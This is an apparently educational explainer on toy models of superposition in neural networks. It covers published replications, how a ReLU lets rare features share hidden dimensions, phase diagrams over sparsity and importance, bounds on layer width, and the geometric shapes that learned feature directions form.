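Kshitij Sachan at Redwood Research reproduced all the plots from the basic experiments and the phase diagrams, and one plot on geometry. Sachan also found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions, so their exact shape depends partly on the choice of ReLU. At DeepMind, Tom McGrath reproduced the basic experiments and the phase diagrams, and solved the smallest case exactly. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI made plots similar to those for the basic results, feature dimensionality, and the sudden drops in loss during training. Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student in Tübingen, later reproduced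 the basic results and the experiments with a privileged basis, and all the findings matched.

These replications show that the paper describes its toy model correctly. Most of them used the paper's artificial data and network, so they are not evidence about language models.

### What the experimenter put in by hand

The trained weights depend on several choices that the experimenter made before training started:

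- The list of features. The input arrives already divided into features, and the loss scores each one separately.
- Independence. Any two features are active together with probability p².
- One direction each. Because its first step is linear, the network has no way to store a feature along a curve, or in a different direction depending on the context.
- Positive values. No feature is ever negative. If features could be negative, antipodal pairs would fail even with one feature active, because a negative value of one would look the same as a positive value of the other.
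- Tied weights. The same matrix writes features into the hidden layer and reads them out, so each feature has one direction and not two. Real networks generally have separate weights for the two jobs. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes earlier work on a toy model that separates them.
- Reconstruction as the only task. The loss rewards the network for copying its input, and the importance weights fix how much each feature matters.

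Tied weights are mostly a convenience, because students don't have to decide which of two directions belongs to a feature. The reconstruction task affects students' conclusions more, because it makes preserving features look like the purpose of a hidden layer. A language model, however, is trained to predict text and can discard anything in its input that doesn't help with that.

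## Why rare features can share a dimension

Storing an extra feature lets the network reconstruct it, but when there are more features than dimensions, the new feature also interferes with the others. In a linear model, the interference always cancels out the gain. A ReLU can remove much of the interference, as long as few features are active at once.

### Why sharing never pays in a linear model

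Without the ReLU, the output for feature i is its own signal, ‖W_i‖² x_i, plus interference from the others and a bias. The best bias corrects for the features' averages. Because the features are independent, the remaining squared error splits into two sums:

L ∝ Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i·W_j)²

Elhage and colleagues adapted this formula from earlier work on linear networks and call its two parts feature benefit and interference. The first sum falls as the network represents more features at full strength. The second rises whenever two directions overlap, whether the overlap is positive or negative.

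The constant of proportionality is the variance of a feature. Making every feature rarer lowers the variance, which shrinks both sums by the same factor, so the best W stays the same and the linear model stores the same features at every sparsity.

Five equally important features in two dimensions show the trade-off:

| Arrangement | First sum | Second sum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at right angles, three dropped | 3 | 0 | 3 |
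| Regular pentagon, length 1 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Regular pentagon, length 0.63 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3 |

A linear model with n features and m dimensions can reconstruct every feature perfectly only if WᵀW is the identity matrix. The identity has rank n, but WᵀW has rank at most m. With equal importances, the lowest possible total loss is n − m, which is 3 in this example. With unequal importances, the minimum is the sum of the n − m smallest importances, which equals the loss from dropping those features. Sharing dimensions in a linear model can therefore match the loss from dropping features but can't go below it.

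Using separate weights to read out the features doesn't change this. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of the length-1 pentagon reduces its total from 7.5 to 3, and no linear readout of any arrangement achieves a lower total.

### Splitting the ReLU model's loss

With a ReLU, the loss no longer has such a simple form, but one can group the inputs by how many features are active:

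L = Sⁿ L₀ + p Sⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + p² Sⁿ⁻² L₂ + … + pⁿ Lₙ

Here L_k is the average error for a given set of k active features, added up over all such sets. L₀ covers the all-zero input and equals Σ_i I_i ReLU(b_i)², so it penalises only positive biases. L₁ covers inputs with one active feature:

L₁ = Σ_i I_i E[(x_i − ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + b_i))²] + Σ_{i≠j} I_j E[ReLU((W_i·W_j) x_i + b_j)²]

E is the average over the active feature's values. The two sums correspond to those in the linear loss, but the interference now passes through a ReLU before it contributes to the loss.

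As S approaches 1, the L₀ and L₁ terms dominate the loss because the other terms have higher powers of p. Inputs with two active features are (n − 1)p/(2S) times as common as inputs with one. For five features, this ratio is 22% when p is 0.1 and 2% when p is 0.01.

This argument requires that few features are active at once, not just that each feature is rare. With n features, each active with probability p, the average number active is np. If a network has 10,000 features and each is active 0.5% of the time, about 50 are active on a typical input, and almost no inputs have exactly one. Sharing dimensions can still be worthwhile in that case, but the explanation has to account for many small interferences adding up.

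### Negative interference and the bias

An antipodal pair works when only one of its features is active because the ReLU sets the negative false signal in the other feature's output to zero. In the linear model, the same overlap would cause an error whenever either feature was active.

Negative interference does no harm unless both features are active. Then each lowers the other's output, and the ReLU can't undo that. Students often overlook this case and conclude that negative interference is always harmless.

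If lengths are fixed and there is no bias, minimising L₁ amounts to spreading points over a sphere so that few are close together. With too many points, some positive overlaps are unavoidable. Trained networks then use a slight negative bias to remove the false signals, and longer arrows to offset the bias's effect on the true signals.

In a regular pentagon with arrows of length 1 and no bias, one active feature with a value between 0 and 1 produces a false signal of 0.31 times that value in each of its two neighbours. The average total squared error is 0.064. Silencing both neighbours completely requires a bias of −0.45 and a squared length of 1.45. This halves the error to 0.032, all of which comes from distorting the active feature.

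A weaker correction, with a bias of −0.26 and a squared length of 1.35, lowers the error to about 0.016. An input of 1 then comes out as 1.09, an input of 0.5 as 0.42, and an input of 0.1 as 0. The network therefore lets some false signals through, because blocking them all would erase too many weak true ones.

### Two on/off features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues' example of two on/off features stored along opposite directions is small enough to work out in full. Each feature is on with probability p, the hidden value is h = f₁ − f₂, and the decoder outputs ReLU(h) for f₁ and ReLU(−h) for f₂:

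| f₁, f₂ | Probability | h | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

Only the last row contributes an error, so the average total error is 2p². Storing f₁ alone and always outputting 0 for f₂ gives an average error of p. Sharing is better when 2p² is less than p, which is true when p is below 1/2. When p is 0.05, the average error is 0.005 for sharing and 0.05 for dropping f₂.

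The comparison is slightly unfair to the network that drops f₂, since it could output the average value p instead of 0. Its error would then be p(1 − p), and sharing would win only when p is below 1/3. But the sharing network can use a bias too. When h is 0, the probability that both features are on is

q = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

If the network uses a squared weight of 1 − q and a bias of q, it outputs q for both features whenever h is 0, and its other outputs stay exact. Its error falls to 2p²(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²), which is below p(1 − p) for every p under 1/2. So the original threshold still holds when both networks use their best biases. At p = 0.4, the error is 0.22 with sharing and 0.24 with a feature dropped.

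A linear decoder has no such advantage. Its best estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. When only f₁ is on, it outputs p + 1/2 for f₁, which is too low when p is small, and p − 1/2 for f₂, which should be 0. Errors of the same size occur when only f₂ is on. Making the features rarer reduces the average error and the variance to be explained at the same rate, so the decoder explains half of each feature's variance at any p. Its total error is p(1 − p), the same as keeping one feature and guessing the other's average.

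### What a weak linear probe can miss

Researchers studying real networks often test whether a layer represents a property by training a linear probe, a linear map that predicts the property from the layer's activations. In this example, a probe would explain only 50% of the variance in f₁, however much data it was trained on. A researcher might conclude that the layer represents f₁ poorly or only in part, but a ReLU can recover f₁ almost perfectly when p is small, so a weak linear probe doesn't show that a feature is absent.

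How well a probe does also depends on how it is scored. A probe that only has to classify f₁ as on or off can apply a nonlinear threshold, calling f₁ on when h is above 1/2. This rule is wrong only when both features are on, so its accuracy is 1 − p², or 99.75% when p is 0.05.

### Three features in a plane

Now put three features in two dimensions, with arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other. Every pair has a dot product of −1/2. The ReLU decoder with no bias gives:

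| True values | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the decoder recovers its value exactly, whatever its strength. When two are equally active, it outputs the right pair but at half their values. When all three are equally active, the arrows cancel, so the hidden vector is the same as when none is active.

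The last two failures have different causes. When two features are active, the hidden vector still contains enough information to recover them. Every point in the plane other than the centre can be written in only one way as a sum of at most two of the arrows with positive weights, so a decoder restricted to such sums can recover both values exactly. When all three features are equally active, no decoder can distinguish this from none being active, even though the arrows are spread as far apart as possible.

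*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* illustrates this by using the three arrows for red, green and blue. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3), because adding the same amount of all three colours doesn't move the point. If every colour contains at most two of the three, each point matches only one colour.

This makes a good exercise because students can work it out by hand. They could first predict the output for two active features, then look for a decoder that does better. The two-feature case shows that the network may still have the information when its output is wrong, though many students will assume it has been lost.

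### Other activation functions

Functions other than the ReLU can also make sharing worthwhile. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, analysed a version of the toy model that raises each output to an odd power r, such as 3. It has no bias, all features are equally important, and their values can be positive or negative. Because values can be negative, negative interference now adds to the loss.

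Sharing a dimension can still help because a power function shrinks small numbers much more than large ones. With one feature active at strength 1, an overlap of 0.1 causes a false signal of only 0.001 after cubing, while the true signal stays at 1. But cubing also shrinks a true value of 0.5 to 0.125 unless the network uses longer arrows.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner measured the gain, meaning how far the best network's loss falls below that of always outputting zero. The following results leave out constant factors:

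- With a linear output, or with no two features sharing, the gain is at most pm.
- With sharing, it reaches pmʳ when there are more than mʳ features and p is no more than about 1/mʳ.

For a cube and ten hidden dimensions, sharing can increase the gain by a factor of about 100 once p is below roughly 1/1000. The advantage shrinks as features become more common. If the features' values follow a suitably regular distribution, such as a normal distribution, the gain is at most on the order of m, however much the features share. At intermediate sparsities, the upper and lower bounds don't meet, and the experiments with 6,000 features and 10 or 15 dimensions didn't show which is closer to the actual gain.

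The proof shows that good arrangements exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. The feature directions are constructed using finite field theory, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner think gradient descent is unlikely to produce anything so structured.

### How wide a layer has to be

When many features are active at once, the required width depends on the decoder and on whether it must work on every input or only on typical ones. Suppose at most k of n features are active, with values between −1 and 1.

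Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that one fixed linear map needs a width m that grows almost as fast as k² to recover every input with k active features, even if the decoder has separate reading weights. In the worst case, the interference from all k active features has the same sign and adds up, so each overlap must be smaller than about 1/k. Random directions typically overlap by about 1/√m, so m must be at least of order k². The decoder must also control the largest overlaps, which raises the required width by a factor of log n, where n is the number of features.

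Sparse optimisation needs a much smaller width than a fixed map. It searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce the observed hidden vector. For suitable feature directions, it exactly recovers every input with k of n features active, using a width of order k log(n/k). With a million features and 20 active, that width is about 220, compared with about 5,500 for a fixed map, ignoring constants.

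Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't remove the near-quadratic width requirement. If an output is positive exactly when its feature is on, then a threshold on the linear reading separates on from off, and Garg and colleagues proved that such thresholds need almost the same width. This is compatible with the two-feature example, where the ReLU reduces the *average* error by handling the common inputs well but still fails when both features are on.

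Typical inputs need much less width. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, showed that when the feature directions are random, a width of order k log n is enough for a linear decoder to succeed with high probability on any one fixed set of k active features out of n. The interference terms have mixed signs and mostly cancel, so their total grows like √k rather than k. The near-quadratic width is needed only to guarantee success on every possible set at once.

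*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* gives an example with 50 on/off features in 25 dimensions, where every pair overlaps by exactly 1/7, positively or negatively. With three features on, an absent feature's reading is at most 3/7 and a present one's is at least 5/7, so a threshold between them always works. With four on, both readings could be 4/7, so no threshold is guaranteed to work. Yet in the paper's illustration, six features are on and a bias of −6/7 still removes every false signal. Multiplying the remaining outputs by 7/3 then brings them back close to 1.

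| Decoder | What it recovers | Width, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every input, approximately | Nearly k², times a logarithm |
| One linear map, random directions | A typical input, approximately | k log n |
| Sparse optimisation | Every input, exactly | k log(n/k) |

These results assume that the feature directions are well chosen or random. Guo and colleagues studied the directions that their 10,000-feature models learned when many features were active at once. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with arrows of substantial length and the other with arrows of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguishes the groups. Even these networks stored more features than they had dimensions.

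The network stores a feature when that adds less error than dropping it. Dropping a feature adds about the same error at any width, but storing it adds less in a wider network because interference falls. As the width m increases, the network therefore stores more features, until it stores all n of them at a critical width of order k log(n/k), where k is now the average number of active features. Sparse optimisation gives the same formula, although the toy model's decoder is far simpler. The decoder only has to keep the average error low, and above the critical width that error continues to fall roughly in proportion to 1/m.

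The claim that a layer can store exponentially many features assumes that k stays fixed as n grows. In the toy model, each feature is independently active with a fixed probability p, so k is about np and grows with n. Elhage and colleagues point out that the required width is then of order np log(1/p), so the number of features can grow only in proportion to the width. More features fit per dimension when they are rarer. Ignoring constants, the formula allows about 145 per dimension at p = 0.001, but only about four at p = 0.1.

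## The phase diagram over sparsity and importance

When a network has too few dimensions to give each feature its own, the features' relative importance affects which ones it keeps. It can drop a feature, store it in a dimension shared with others, or give it a dimension of its own. Elhage and colleagues mapped these three outcomes in a phase diagram, named after the physics charts that show whether water is ice, liquid or steam at each temperature and pressure.

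### Making the diagram

The smallest version has two features and one hidden dimension. Feature 1 always has importance 1. The importance I of feature 2 runs from 0.1 to 10 along one axis, and the features' shared probability p runs from 1 to 0.01 along the other. "Toy Models of Superposition" calls the second axis sparsity, but its values are densities (1 − S, where S is sparsity). A student who sets S to 1.0 will train on inputs that are always zero.

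At each point, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They then coloured the point using feature 2's length and sharing score:

| Outcome for feature 2 | Weights | Length | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | [1, 0] | 0 | 0 |
| Shared | [1, −1] | 1 | 1 |
| Own dimension | [0, 1] | 1 | 0 |

*Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)* has no section named for the phase diagram, but code that trains many copies of the model at once can produce it. The only change needed is to give each copy its own importance values. A 20 by 20 grid with ten copies at each point requires 4,000 networks, which together have only 16,000 weights and biases.

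Plotting the best copy at each point as well as the average is useful because, near a boundary, some copies may settle on one solution and others on another. Their average then has a colour that matches no single network.

### Fitting a curve to a square

*Even Smaller Models of Superposition*, a teaching notebook on this two-feature model, plots each input as a point in a square, with one feature on each axis. Because the network has only one hidden dimension, its outputs all lie on a single curve. A linear network can only produce a straight line, which fits a filled square badly.

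This picture explains the phase diagram. The weights [1, 0] produce outputs along the bottom edge of the square, and [0, 1] along the left edge. The weights [1, −1] with a ReLU produce both edges, because the ReLU folds the line into an L with its corner at the origin. An input lies inside the square with probability p², on one of the two edges with probability 2p(1 − p), and at the corner otherwise. As features become rarer, more inputs lie exactly on the L.

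Under the uniform distribution, a feature's average square is p/3. Without a bias, dropping feature 1 therefore adds p/3 to the expected loss, and dropping feature 2 adds Ip/3.

The antipodal pair makes errors only when both features are active. If their values are 0.9 and 0.4, the hidden value is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Both outputs are too low by 0.4, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two uniform values averages 1/6, so the pair's expected loss is p²(1 + I)/6.

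Sharing therefore beats dropping feature 2 when

p < 2I/(1 + I)

and beats dropping feature 1 when

p < 2/(1 + I)

Both conditions must hold. The first is the stricter one when I is below 1, and the second when I is above 1:

| I | Sharing wins when p is below | Best solution above that |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | Drop feature 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None, since p cannot exceed 1 |
| 10 | 0.18 | Drop feature 1 |

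With importance on a logarithmic scale, the diagram is symmetric about I = 1. When features are rare, the network drops feature 2 only if I is below about p/2. At p = 0.01 this threshold is about 0.005, far outside the plotted range, so the two features share a dimension along the entire sparse edge of the diagram.

### What a bias changes

The real network has a bias, which it can use to output a dropped feature's average value, p/2. Dropping feature 2 then costs only I(p/3 − p²/4). If the antipodal pair stays as it was, the conditions for sharing become

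p < 4I/(2 + 5I) and p < 4/(5 + 2I)

The limit falls from 0.18 to 0.16 when I is 0.1 or 10, and from 1 to 0.57 when I is 1. The correction matters most for common features because their averages are furthest from zero.

But this comparison uses a bias only for the dropped feature. At p = 0.6 and equal importance, dropping a feature and guessing its average gives a loss of 0.110, while the plain antipodal pair gives 0.120. If the pair instead has a squared weight of 0.8 and a bias of 0.2 on both outputs, its loss falls to 0.099, and sharing the dimension is again better than dropping a feature.

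With equal importances, sharing beats dropping at every p below 1 once the pair can adjust its weights and bias. With a squared weight of 1/2, a bias of p/2, and no ReLU, the pair would have exactly the same loss as dropping a feature and guessing its average. Adding the ReLU never increases the loss, because the true values are never negative, and it lowers the loss whenever one feature is off and the other is above p. The on/off features of the previous section behave the same way.

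A student who compares only the three simple solutions could therefore put the boundary at either 1 or 0.57, depending on which of them has a bias. The trained networks are a useful check on this algebra.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues made a second diagram with three features and two hidden dimensions. Features 1 and 2 have importance 1, and feature 3 has importance I. They compared four solutions, whose losses without a bias follow from the same calculation:

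| Solution | Outcome for feature 3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Drop feature 3 | Dropped | Ip/3 |
| Drop feature 1 or 2 | Own dimension | p/3 |
| Pair feature 3 with feature 1 or 2 | Shared | p²(1 + I)/6 |
| Pair features 1 and 2 | Own dimension | p²/3 |

When I is below 1, the boundary between dropping and sharing is the same as before. When I is above 1, feature 3 gets its own dimension at every p below 1, because the network does better by pairing the two less important features. The boundary between sharing and a dedicated dimension is now a vertical line at I = 1.

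A feature with p = 0.01 and I = 10 shares a dimension in the two-feature diagram but has one to itself here. Its frequency and importance are the same in both cases, and only the numbers of features and dimensions differ.

The comparison leaves out the solution where all three features share the plane as a triangle. With equal importances, unit lengths and no bias, the triangle has a loss of (3p² + p³)/8, which is always more than p²/3, so leaving it out makes no difference, at least in that case.

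### McGrath's exact solution

Comparing only hand-picked solutions can miss a better one. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath calculated the exact loss of the two-feature model for every pair of weights, leaving out the bias. When features are common and both are important, the best weights are both about 0.71, rather than opposite in sign. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime because the network outputs the same blend for both features. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realised this could happen without correlated features.

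In the picture of the square, the confused solution is the diagonal. If both features are always active and equally important, its loss is 1/12, a quarter of the loss of any of the three original solutions without a bias. It can be hard to spot in a plot that colours points by length and sharing, because its length of 0.71 and sharing of 0.5 make it look like a faded version of the antipodal pair. The entry of WᵀW for the two features distinguishes them, since it is 0.5 for the confused solution and −1 for the antipodal pair.

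Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, calculated that the switch happens at p = 0.58 when the features are equally important. The antipodal pair has lower loss below that value, and the confused solution has lower loss above it. The best antipodal weights approach 1 and −1 for very rare features. Their squared magnitude is (8 − 5p)/(8 − 6p), so their magnitude grows to 1.06 at the switch.

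McGrath found that the best weights often change smoothly with sparsity, and that this explains the blurred area in the diagram where the three regions meet. But the change from the antipodal to the confused solution appears to be a jump.

Gerraty showed that both solutions are local minima at every sparsity, so training can end in the wrong one. Without a bias, two small weights that start with the same sign keep it under small gradient steps, so about half of random starts end in the confused solution. This happens even at p = 0.1, where the confused solution's loss is nine times that of the antipodal pair.

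When importances are equal, adding a bias removes this trap. In a linear model with the right biases, every direction of the weight vector gives the same loss, so the weights can move away from the confused solution without raising the loss. As soon as they do, one of the biases becomes negative. The ReLU then sets that output to zero, its correct value, whenever both features are off, and the loss falls. Students can see this by training from the same starting weights with and without a bias.

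### What "phase change" means

In the simple calculation, each solution's loss changes smoothly with p and I, and the best solution switches where two of the loss curves cross. At I = 0.5, for example, the curves for sharing and dropping cross at p = 0.67. The best weight for feature 2 is −1 just below this value and 0 just above it. The lowest achievable loss doesn't jump at the crossing, but its slope with respect to p suddenly halves, which physicists call a first-order change.

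Elhage and colleagues said that they used "phase change" loosely, to mean a discontinuous change. In physics, the term often refers to a discontinuity that appears only as the number of particles goes to infinity, a limit that doesn't exist for a network with two weights.

Each point in the diagram represents a separate set of networks, trained from scratch at one value of p and one of I, so the diagram doesn't show a change during training. Students who have read about sudden drops in loss during training can easily confuse those drops with the phase changes in the diagram.

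Elhage and colleagues saw the sharp boundaries as a reason for hope. If superposition faded gradually, researchers might reduce it but never remove it, whereas a phase change implies a region with no superposition. The team could eliminate superposition from its toy models by penalising large hidden activations, but this raised the loss.

The two-feature diagram gives only weak support for this hope. For rare features, the network avoids superposition only if one feature is more than about 2/p times as important as the other. If each is active once in a million inputs, that threshold is two million. Elhage and colleagues expect language models to have many features at least that rare, so the region without superposition may exist but be of little practical use.

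### A model where the boundaries can be calculated

The boundaries so far come from very small models. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, found exact boundaries for any number of features by changing the model. Their network has to compute Σ v_i x_i², a weighted sum of the squared features where v_i is the importance of feature i, rather than reconstruct its inputs. Each of its m neurons squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network adds up the results.

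The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so unlike those in the original model they can be negative. With the best bias, the expected loss is

L = (κ − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)²

where κ is the average of x_i⁴. The first sum is the cost of representing features at the wrong strength and the second is interference, much as in the linear autoencoder. But here sparsity changes the balance between them. A rare feature needs larger values when active to keep its variance at 1, and this raises κ. The interference term stays the same, so sharing becomes relatively cheaper.

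Scherlis and colleagues treated the hidden dimensions as a budget and asked how much of a dimension each feature should get. The best allocation depends on a threshold λ, which is set so that the shares add up to m:

- If v_i is below 2λ/(κ − 1), the network drops the feature.
- If v_i is above λ, the feature gets a whole dimension.
- In between, it gets a fraction of one.

When κ is 3 or less, the middle range is empty, and the network gives the m most important features a dimension each and drops the rest. When κ is above 3, each extra fraction of a dimension is worth less to a feature than the one before, so the network does better by spreading its m dimensions across more features. A normal distribution has κ = 3, which is at the threshold.

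If active features are uniformly distributed between −a and a, then κ = 9/(5p), and sharing is possible only when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.1, κ is 18, and among features that share, the most important can be up to 8.5 times as important as the least important. For example, with six features in three dimensions, five of them with importance 1, the network drops the sixth if its importance is below 0.18 and gives it a dimension of its own if its importance is above 2.1.

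This diagram differs from the original one. When features are common, a single sharp line separates the features the model drops from those it gives a dedicated dimension. The line ends at κ = 3, and beyond that point a feature's share of a dimension rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the feature becomes more important. In the ReLU autoencoder, the share stays close to 1/2 over a large region, presumably because the features form antipodal pairs.

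### Activation functions and width

Sachan had already found in an early replication that the autoencoder's diagram changes with the activation function. Scherlis and colleagues then compared the autoencoder with their own model, using squares, ReLU and GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Their model's diagram kept the same general shape with all three. The autoencoder had a wider region of sharing, and its diagram also depended on how many features were competing. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could remain in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other, but this didn't happen with six features in five dimensions.

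Guo and colleagues' phase diagram for their 10,000-feature models has different axes, the network's width and the average number of active features. The colour shows the fraction of features the network stores, which reaches 1 at the critical width.

Here the change is continuous: the stored fraction rises gradually instead of jumping. It is also closer to what physicists mean by a phase transition. The boundary is strictly sharp only in the limit where the width and the number of active features are large and the total number of features is far larger still. The number of stored features per dimension is highest around the boundary and above 1 on both sides, so superposition occurs on both sides, with partial storage on one and full storage on the other.

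Guo and colleagues also made some features more common than others, with frequencies that follow a power law. The network stores the common features first. Compared with equal frequencies, it needs a greater width to store all the features, but its loss is lower.

These results make the two-feature diagram harder to interpret. The narrow networks with equal frequencies can store one feature and drop another with the same p and importance.

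### Why real features have no place on the diagram

After making the diagram, students may try to place a language model's features on it, which assumes that each feature in a real network has one known sparsity and one known importance, and that these two numbers determine how the network stores it. For example, they might expect a feature for French text to get its own dimension because it seems common and important, and a feature for an obscure town to share a dimension or not be represented at all.

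In the toy model, the experimenter chooses both the sparsity and the importance of the features. In a language model, the true features are unknown, so nobody can count how often each one is active. For the same reason, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out, researchers can measure superposition exactly in the toy model but not in a real model.

Even with a complete list of features, their sparsity and importance would not be fixed. How often a feature is active depends on the text. Its importance depends on how much worse the model's predictions would be without it, which varies with context and with the information other features already provide. As the three-feature diagram shows, two features with the same coordinates can also have different outcomes.

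Swapping the activation function makes the problem easy to see. Students can replace max(out, 0) with max(out, 0.5 × out) in the training code, so that the network halves negative outputs instead of setting them to zero. They should first predict what will happen to a feature with p = 0.01 and I = 0.1.

With a ReLU, this feature shares a dimension, since 0.01 is well below the limit of 0.18. With the new function, the network drops it. In an antipodal pair, each active feature now causes a false signal of −1/2 times its value in the other's output, even when only one is active. Making the features rarer therefore no longer makes the interference negligible compared with the benefit of storing both.

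For very rare features, the network now shares the dimension only when I is between 1/7 and 7. The change at the edge of this range is also gradual. Feature 2 has a length of only about 0.53 at I = 0.2, and this shrinks to zero as I falls to 1/7. Changing one line of code therefore moved the boundary and removed the sudden jump, even though p and I mean the same as before.

Changing the loss can have an even larger effect. If the loss counts errors only on active features, the weights [1, 1] reconstruct any single active feature perfectly without a ReLU, because the loss ignores the false signal in the other output. With this kind of loss, *alternative models of superposition* fits dozens of features into two dimensions.

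## The geometric shapes that features form

The phase diagram uses one colour for every feature that shares a dimension, whether with one other feature or with many. To tell these cases apart, Elhage and colleagues defined feature dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies. They measured it in a larger network whose features were all equally common and equally important. The values clustered at a few simple fractions, each matching a geometric shape.

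### Measuring a feature's share

The dimensionality of feature i is

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

The sum includes feature i itself, so the denominator is the feature's squared length plus the sharing score used to read trained weights. A feature that overlaps with no other feature has D = 1.

With arrows of length 1, the common cases are easy to work out:

- In an antipodal pair, the dot products are 1 and −1, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
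- In a triangle, each arrow has a cosine of −1/2 with each of the other two, so D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.
- In a pentagon, each arrow has two neighbours at 72 degrees (cosine 0.309) and two more arrows at 144 degrees (cosine −0.809). The squares are 0.095 and 0.655, so D = 1/(1 + 0.191 + 1.309) = 2/5.

Each answer is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. This holds whenever arrows of equal length form a tight frame, which means they cover every direction of their space equally. More precisely, the squares of the arrows' dot products with a unit vector add up to the same total whichever way that vector points.

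Scherlis and colleagues showed that, for uncorrelated features with equal variance, D_i is the squared correlation between the feature's value and its linear reading, before the bias and the ReLU. D = 1/2 therefore doesn't mean that the model's output only half recovers the feature. A rare feature in an antipodal pair has D = 1/2, yet the ReLU recovers it almost perfectly.

Like the sharing score, the measure doesn't depend on the signs of the overlaps. Reversing one arrow of a triangle leaves all three values at 2/3, although the reversed arrow now has a harmful positive overlap of 1/2 with each of the others.

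### Why the values add up to at most m

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the dimensionalities seemed to add up to the number of hidden dimensions, m, when the network packed its features efficiently. Scherlis and colleagues, who call the same quantity capacity, proved that the total cannot exceed m. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof.

It uses the m-by-m matrix F = WWᵀ, which records how crowded each direction of the hidden space is. The sum of squared dot products (W_i·W_j)² over all j equals W_iᵀFW_i, so

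D_i = ‖W_i‖⁴ / (W_iᵀFW_i)

Suppose the arrows span all m dimensions, so that F has an inverse. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

‖W_i‖⁴ ≤ (W_iᵀFW_i)(W_iᵀF⁻¹W_i)

and therefore D_i ≤ W_iᵀF⁻¹W_i. Adding up the right-hand side over all features gives the trace of F⁻¹F. That is the trace of an m-by-m identity matrix, which is m.

The values of D can add up to less than the number of dimensions in the space. For example, two arrows of length 1 in a plane, 60 degrees apart, have D = 0.8 each, for a total of 1.6 out of 2. At a right angle, they would have D = 1 each and use both dimensions fully.

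Scherlis and colleagues also worked out every arrangement that reaches the limit. The features must split into blocks at right angles to one another, with a tight frame inside each block. Many arrangements meet this condition. For example, three features in a plane can reach the total of 2 either as a triangle, with 2/3 of a dimension each, or as an antipodal pair plus a feature with its own dimension.

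### 400 features in 30 dimensions

For the main experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained ReLU output models with 400 features and m = 30 hidden dimensions, varying only the sparsity. They first calculated the average number of dimensions per stored feature, m/Σ‖W_i‖², where the denominator roughly counts the stored features.

As features become rarer, this average falls unevenly, with one plateau at 1 and a wide one at 1/2. At the second plateau, the network stores about 60 features as 30 antipodal pairs.

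Geometry probably explains why that plateau is so wide. In m dimensions, at most 2m arrows can be arranged so that no two have a positive dot product, and the only way to fit 2m is as m antipodal pairs at right angles. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes all negative interference, so the network can store up to 60 features without any interference on such inputs, but a 61st would create some.

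The plateau at 1 can occur even when no feature has a whole dimension to itself. When equally important features are always active, nothing favours one feature over another, and the network can preserve any 30 directions of the 400-dimensional input. Each feature may then get only a fraction of a dimension, about 30/400 or 0.075 if the network treats them all alike. The average is still 1 because the squared lengths add up to 30.

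Plotting D for every feature separately shows more detail. Besides dropped features at 0, the points cluster at five values:

| D | Shape | Features | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 |
| 2/3 | Triangle | 3 | 2 |
| 1/2 | Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 |
| 2/5 | Pentagon | 5 | 2 |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism | 8 | 3 |

A square antiprism looks like a cube with its top face turned by 45 degrees.

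### Points on a sphere

Several of these shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons that repel one another would settle on the surface of a sphere. Eight electrons form a square antiprism, not a cube. The toy model's feature directions repel one another in a similar way, except that the repulsion disappears once two directions are at least 90 degrees apart.

It is odd that shapes from three-dimensional space turn up in a hidden layer with 30 dimensions. The case of five electrons suggests a reason. They settle into a triangular bipyramid, with three points around the equator and one at each pole. Five features in three dimensions would average 3/5 of a dimension each, but the plot has points at 2/3 and 1/2 rather than a cluster at 3/5, because the bipyramid is a triangle and an antipodal pair at right angles to each other. An octahedron likewise consists of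 three antipodal pairs.

Elhage and colleagues suggested that good arrangements of features in many dimensions may often split into small shapes at right angles to one another. Features in different shapes can't interfere, so each feature receives false signals from only a few others, even when many are active.

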